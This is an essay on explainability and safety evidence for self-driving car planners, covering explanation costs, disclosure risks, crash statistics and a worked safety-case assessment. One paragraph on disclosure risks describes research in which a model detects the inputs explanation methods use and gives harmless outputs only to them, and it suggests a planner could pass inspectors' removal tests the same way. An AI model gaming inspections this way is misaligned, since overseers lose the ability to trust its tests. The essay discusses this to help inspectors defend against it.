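Suppose a scene contains 30 objects and each run of the model, or pass, takes 10 milliseconds. Reading attention weights needs only the pass the model already makes. A removal test needs 31 passes, and exact Shapley values need $2^{30}$, more than a billion. The table shows how long the passes take when run one after another, and how far a car travels in that time at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

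| Method | Passes | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0.01 s | 0.15 m |
| Removal test | 31 | 0.31 s | 4.65 m |
| Shapley values from 200 random orders | about 6,000 | 60 s | 900 m |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days | 161,000 km |

A graphics card can run many passes at once, so a removal test could take much less than 0.31 seconds. The delay matters only if someone or something in the car has to wait for the explanation. An engineer reviewing a recording can wait a minute for Shapley values. The car can also brake first and compute the explanation afterwards, as long as the two calculations don't compete for the same processor.

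For explanations that the car needs live, developers can train a small network to imitate a slow method. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, did this for a planner that they had trained on six driving rules. The rules concern collisions, lane boundaries, speed limits, physically possible movement, comfort and progress along the route. Each has a cost $J_i$ that grows as the planned path $X$ breaks the rule more badly. The slow method measures the "pressure" from each rule:

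$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert \nabla_X J_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\nabla_X J_i$ lists how fast the cost changes with each of the $D$ numbers in the path. A high pressure means that a small change to the path would greatly change that rule's cost.

The small network estimates all six pressures in 8 milliseconds, while the slow method takes 63. Planning took about a quarter of a second per step with or without the small network, and almost half a second with the slow method.

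The small network imitates the slow method only moderately well. In three sets of simulated drives, the two agreed on the most important rule in 70.6 to 71.9 per cent of frames. The correlation between their rankings was 0.54 to 0.57, where 1 would be perfect. The small network could therefore give a passenger a different reason from the slow method in almost three frames out of ten.

Even the slow method can miss the reason for a manoeuvre. At the invented junction, if the planner has already slowed enough to leave the cyclist a safe gap, the collision rule adds almost no penalty and exerts almost no pressure on the path. The explanation might then give comfort or progress as the reason, although the planner slowed for the cyclist. The method identifies the rules that the finished path strains. This helps find risky plans but doesn't establish what caused them.

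### What disclosure can give away

The evidence that disclosure exposes trade secrets comes mostly from the companies that want to keep them. Waymo called the number of cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout a trade secret, then published it three weeks later, which suggests that the number was not very sensitive. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that companies had redacted at least part of nearly every crash narrative they sent to NHTSA and had blacked out some completely. These redactions show that companies prefer secrecy, but not that disclosure would harm them.

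Detailed explanations can make a model easier to copy. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that copying a model takes far fewer queries if it returns gradients along with its answers. This is a good reason not to give the public unlimited access to gradients. The risk is much smaller for an explanation such as "slowing for a cyclist", which reveals almost nothing about the network's parameters.

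Attackers can also use a network's parameters. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used the parameters of a sign-reading network to work out where to put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The network then read it as a speed limit sign in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. Secrecy gives only partial protection, though, because an attack designed for one network often works on another. Publishing a weakness the company has not yet repaired is probably riskier than publishing how the model generally works, since an attacker could use the weakness at once.

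A company that knows how inspectors test its cars can design them to pass. Volkswagen did this with diesel engines, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and other researchers showed in 2020 that explanations can be manipulated in a similar way. Two popular explanation methods alter a model's inputs and measure how its output changes. The researchers built a classifier that relied on race when applied to real people, but detected the altered inputs and gave harmless outputs for them. A planner could pass a removal test in the same way if it learned to recognise a queue of cars with the first one missing. Inspectors can make this harder by keeping their test scenes secret and comparing the results with recordings from the road.

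Most of these risks depend on who receives the information, so a company can disclose much more to an inspector than to the public.

| Recipient | What they should see | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers | The whole system and its records | The inspector's secret test scenes |
| Approval authority and its assessors | The model, logs, test results and known faults, in confidence | Nothing relevant to safety |
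| Crash investigators | The full record of the crash, and a working copy of the software | Nothing relevant to the crash |
| Researchers and the public | Mileage, crashes and stoppages by place and month, and the main claims and results of the safety case | Parameters and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Passengers | A short, tested reason for an unusual manoeuvre on their own ride | Other people's personal data |

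### Can explanations warn of danger?

Transparency can also make driving safer by exposing faults before they cause a crash, such as a planner's reliance on the lead car or Uber's failure to account for people crossing mid-block in its design.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether explanations can also reveal risky plans automatically. They suspected that a planner is more likely to go wrong when it depends on a small part of what its cameras see. To find the parts that matter, they divided the images from six cameras into patches and searched for sets of patches with a high score:

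$$F(S) = -\lambda_1 \lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert + \lambda_2 \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original path, $\hat{y}(S)$ is the path when the planner receives only the patches in $S$, and $\hat{y}(V \setminus S)$ is the path when it receives all the others. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. A set scores well if the path stays about the same with only those patches and changes a lot without them.

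They then measured how concentrated the importance was. One of their three measures was entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total importance at point $j$. If four points each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it falls to 0.17. The other two measures were the spread of importance within each camera's image and how unevenly the cameras shared it.

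The researchers tested three end-to-end planners on 150 recorded scenes. Combining the three measures gave a score of 0.77 for detecting planned paths that would hit something. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of one such path and one collision-free path, the method gives the dangerous one the higher risk score 77 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The score was about the same on scenes the researchers had kept out of the fitting. The number and layout of objects in the scene predicted collisions much less well, with scores between 0.55 and 0.64 for the three planners, so the method isn't merely detecting crowded streets.

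A detector with a score of 0.77 would still raise too many false alarms for a company to let it brake the car. If 10 of 1,000 planned paths would hit something, a detector of about this quality could catch 7 of them while also flagging roughly 300 of the 990 safe ones.

The method is more useful for choosing which recordings an engineer should review. Yang and colleagues flagged the 10 per cent of cases with the highest risk scores. These included 40 to 42 per cent of the 10 per cent with the largest path errors, about four times as many as a random selection would.

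The analysis took between 3 and 21 minutes per case, which is acceptable because this use doesn't require speed. The rule pressures from Ye and colleagues are fast enough for live use but give a weaker warning. On one set of simulated drives, collisions were only about 1.6 times as common as usual in the tenth of frames with the highest collision pressure.

The "collisions" in the camera study were overlaps between a planned path and objects in a recording, not real crashes. The study also doesn't show that relying on a small part of the image causes bad plans, because a difficult scene might cause both. This uncertainty matters little for sorting recordings, but it matters for repairing the planner, because training it to rely on more of the image might leave the real fault in place.

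### What a good crash record shows

Supporters of opaque systems can point to the record of Waymo's driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which US insurers fund, compared the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The figures exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

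Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often don't report real crashes, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers had to decide which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. After removing duplicates and irrelevant records, they had 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars and counted 64 as reportable.

The choice of which incidents to exclude is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. To reach that number, about 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers excluded would have to be reportable crashes. The researchers also counted every doubtful case as a crash, which raised Waymo's total.

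The record is thus strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on these roads, but it leaves several questions open.

Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. The overall figure of 68 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers around a cyclist at a junction.

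Fatal crashes are rarer still. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which works out to an average of only 1.1 over the distance Waymo's cars covered. Waymo's cars had none, but human drivers would also have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower than the human rate.

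Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure of 79 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). But nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This is a benefit only if the empty trips replace other driving rather than add traffic.

Results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Crash counts also exclude a blocked ambulance, a passenger bruised by needless braking, or a cyclist who had to swerve. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

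The researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. Judging cars by their results therefore also depends on transparency, but it requires mileage and crash reports rather than explanations of a model's decisions. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale. But in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he warns that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

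### A readable system or a better record

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

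Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. In one of her examples, a few short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether people would be arrested again about as well as a complicated commercial score did. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

Her argument is strongest for the parts of a self-driving car whose inputs already have clear meanings, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. It is harder to apply to camera images, because no short list of rules can identify a cyclist from pixels. Her proposed rule also leaves open what to do when the readable system crashes more often than the opaque one.

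The case for judging by results is strongest in that situation, because people injured in additional crashes gain little from a clear account of what went wrong. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a viral video or a single incident, Smart Cities Dive reported. The philosopher Alex John London makes a related point about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to, because they could observe its effects.

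Driving software changes from month to month, so a driving record built up with one version is weaker evidence about the next. Engineers can use an explanation method to test the new version on recorded scenes before it drives on the road, although they can also test it in an ordinary simulation.

The choice depends heavily on whether a readable system helps engineers repair faults faster. Suppose an opaque system has 1.28 crashes per million miles and improves by 10 per cent a year, while a readable one starts at 1.60 and improves by 20 per cent a year. If both fleets drive the same distance every year, the readable system has a lower crash rate from the third year, but its total number of crashes stays higher until the sixth. If both improved at the same percentage rate, the readable system would always have the higher crash rate.

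Nobody has measured these rates of improvement for comparable driving systems. Without that evidence, it is hard to justify choosing a system that clearly crashes more often just because engineers can read it. When the records are too short to tell the systems apart, the company should follow Rudin's rule and choose the readable one.

A company may also let an opaque planner drive and add a simple, readable system that brakes if the car is about to hit something. Rudin's argument applies well to this backup, because the braking rule can be short enough for an assessor to check completely.

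### A decision for one safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a district with many cyclists. Its planner is opaque but has a good record in a neighbouring district. An assessor has to decide whether the safety case supports the expansion. The company makes three claims. The results in the table are invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
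| The cars crash less often than human drivers | Statistics | Crashes and mileage for the current software on similar roads | 25 crashes in 20 million miles, where human drivers would have 80 |
| The planner slows at junctions because it detects crossing cyclists | Explanation | Delete the cyclist and the lead car separately in 200 junction scenes | In 16 scenes, the slowing depended on the lead car and not on the cyclist |
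| The car stops even if the planner ignores a cyclist | Independent safety mechanism | Switch off the planner's braking on a test track | The backup stopped in time in 298 of 300 tests |

To check the claim about crash rates, the assessor needs counts but doesn't need to know how the planner works. The record supports this claim, provided the roads are similar and the company has reported every crash.

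The same record can't show that the cars rarely hit cyclists. At the human rate in the IIHS study, about one crash with a cyclist per 20 million miles, the company would need roughly 60 million miles without such a crash to be 95 per cent confident that its cars do better, and it has driven only 20 million. Waiting for better statistics would expose cyclists to the risk the assessor wants to measure.

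The claim about cyclists also contains the word "because", so the assessor needs to test what causes the planner to slow, not just collect examples of it slowing near cyclists. The removal test shows that something other than the cyclist caused the slowing in 8 per cent of the scenes, so the assessor should reject the claim.

The backup then becomes very important, because it must detect the cyclist without waiting for the planner or for any explanation. At 8 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 5.3 metres to stop. If the backup takes 0.3 seconds to react, that adds 2.4 metres, for a total of 7.7. The cyclist crosses 18 metres ahead, so the backup has about 1.3 seconds to detect her before it must begin its response.

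Two failures in 300 tests is a good result, but with so few tests the true failure rate could be as high as 2 per cent. In the worst case, the planner would fail to slow in 8 per cent of encounters and the backup would fail in 2 per cent of those, which gives 1 dangerous failure in every 625 encounters. A fleet with 500 such encounters a day could have nearly one dangerous failure a day. The planner's real failure rate is probably lower, because a lead car will often make it slow anyway, but the company would be relying on a lead car happening to be there.

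Even this calculation assumes that the planner and the backup fail independently. If both depend on the same camera software and it misses a cyclist, both could fail. The assessor should therefore check which sensors and programs the two systems share, and repeat the track tests with the cyclist missing from the planner's object list. A backup with its own radar or lidar and its own detection software would be more convincing.

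The assessor should refuse the expansion for now, despite the good crash record. The company can keep operating in the neighbouring district if similar junctions are rare there and the cars avoid them. It should retrain the planner on scenes where a cyclist crosses with no lead car present, then repeat the removal tests on junctions that its engineers have not seen.

If the new planner passes, the company could start with a few cars and log every time the backup overrides the planner. Overrides will be far more common than crashes, so a rise in overrides could reveal a new fault before anyone gets hurt.
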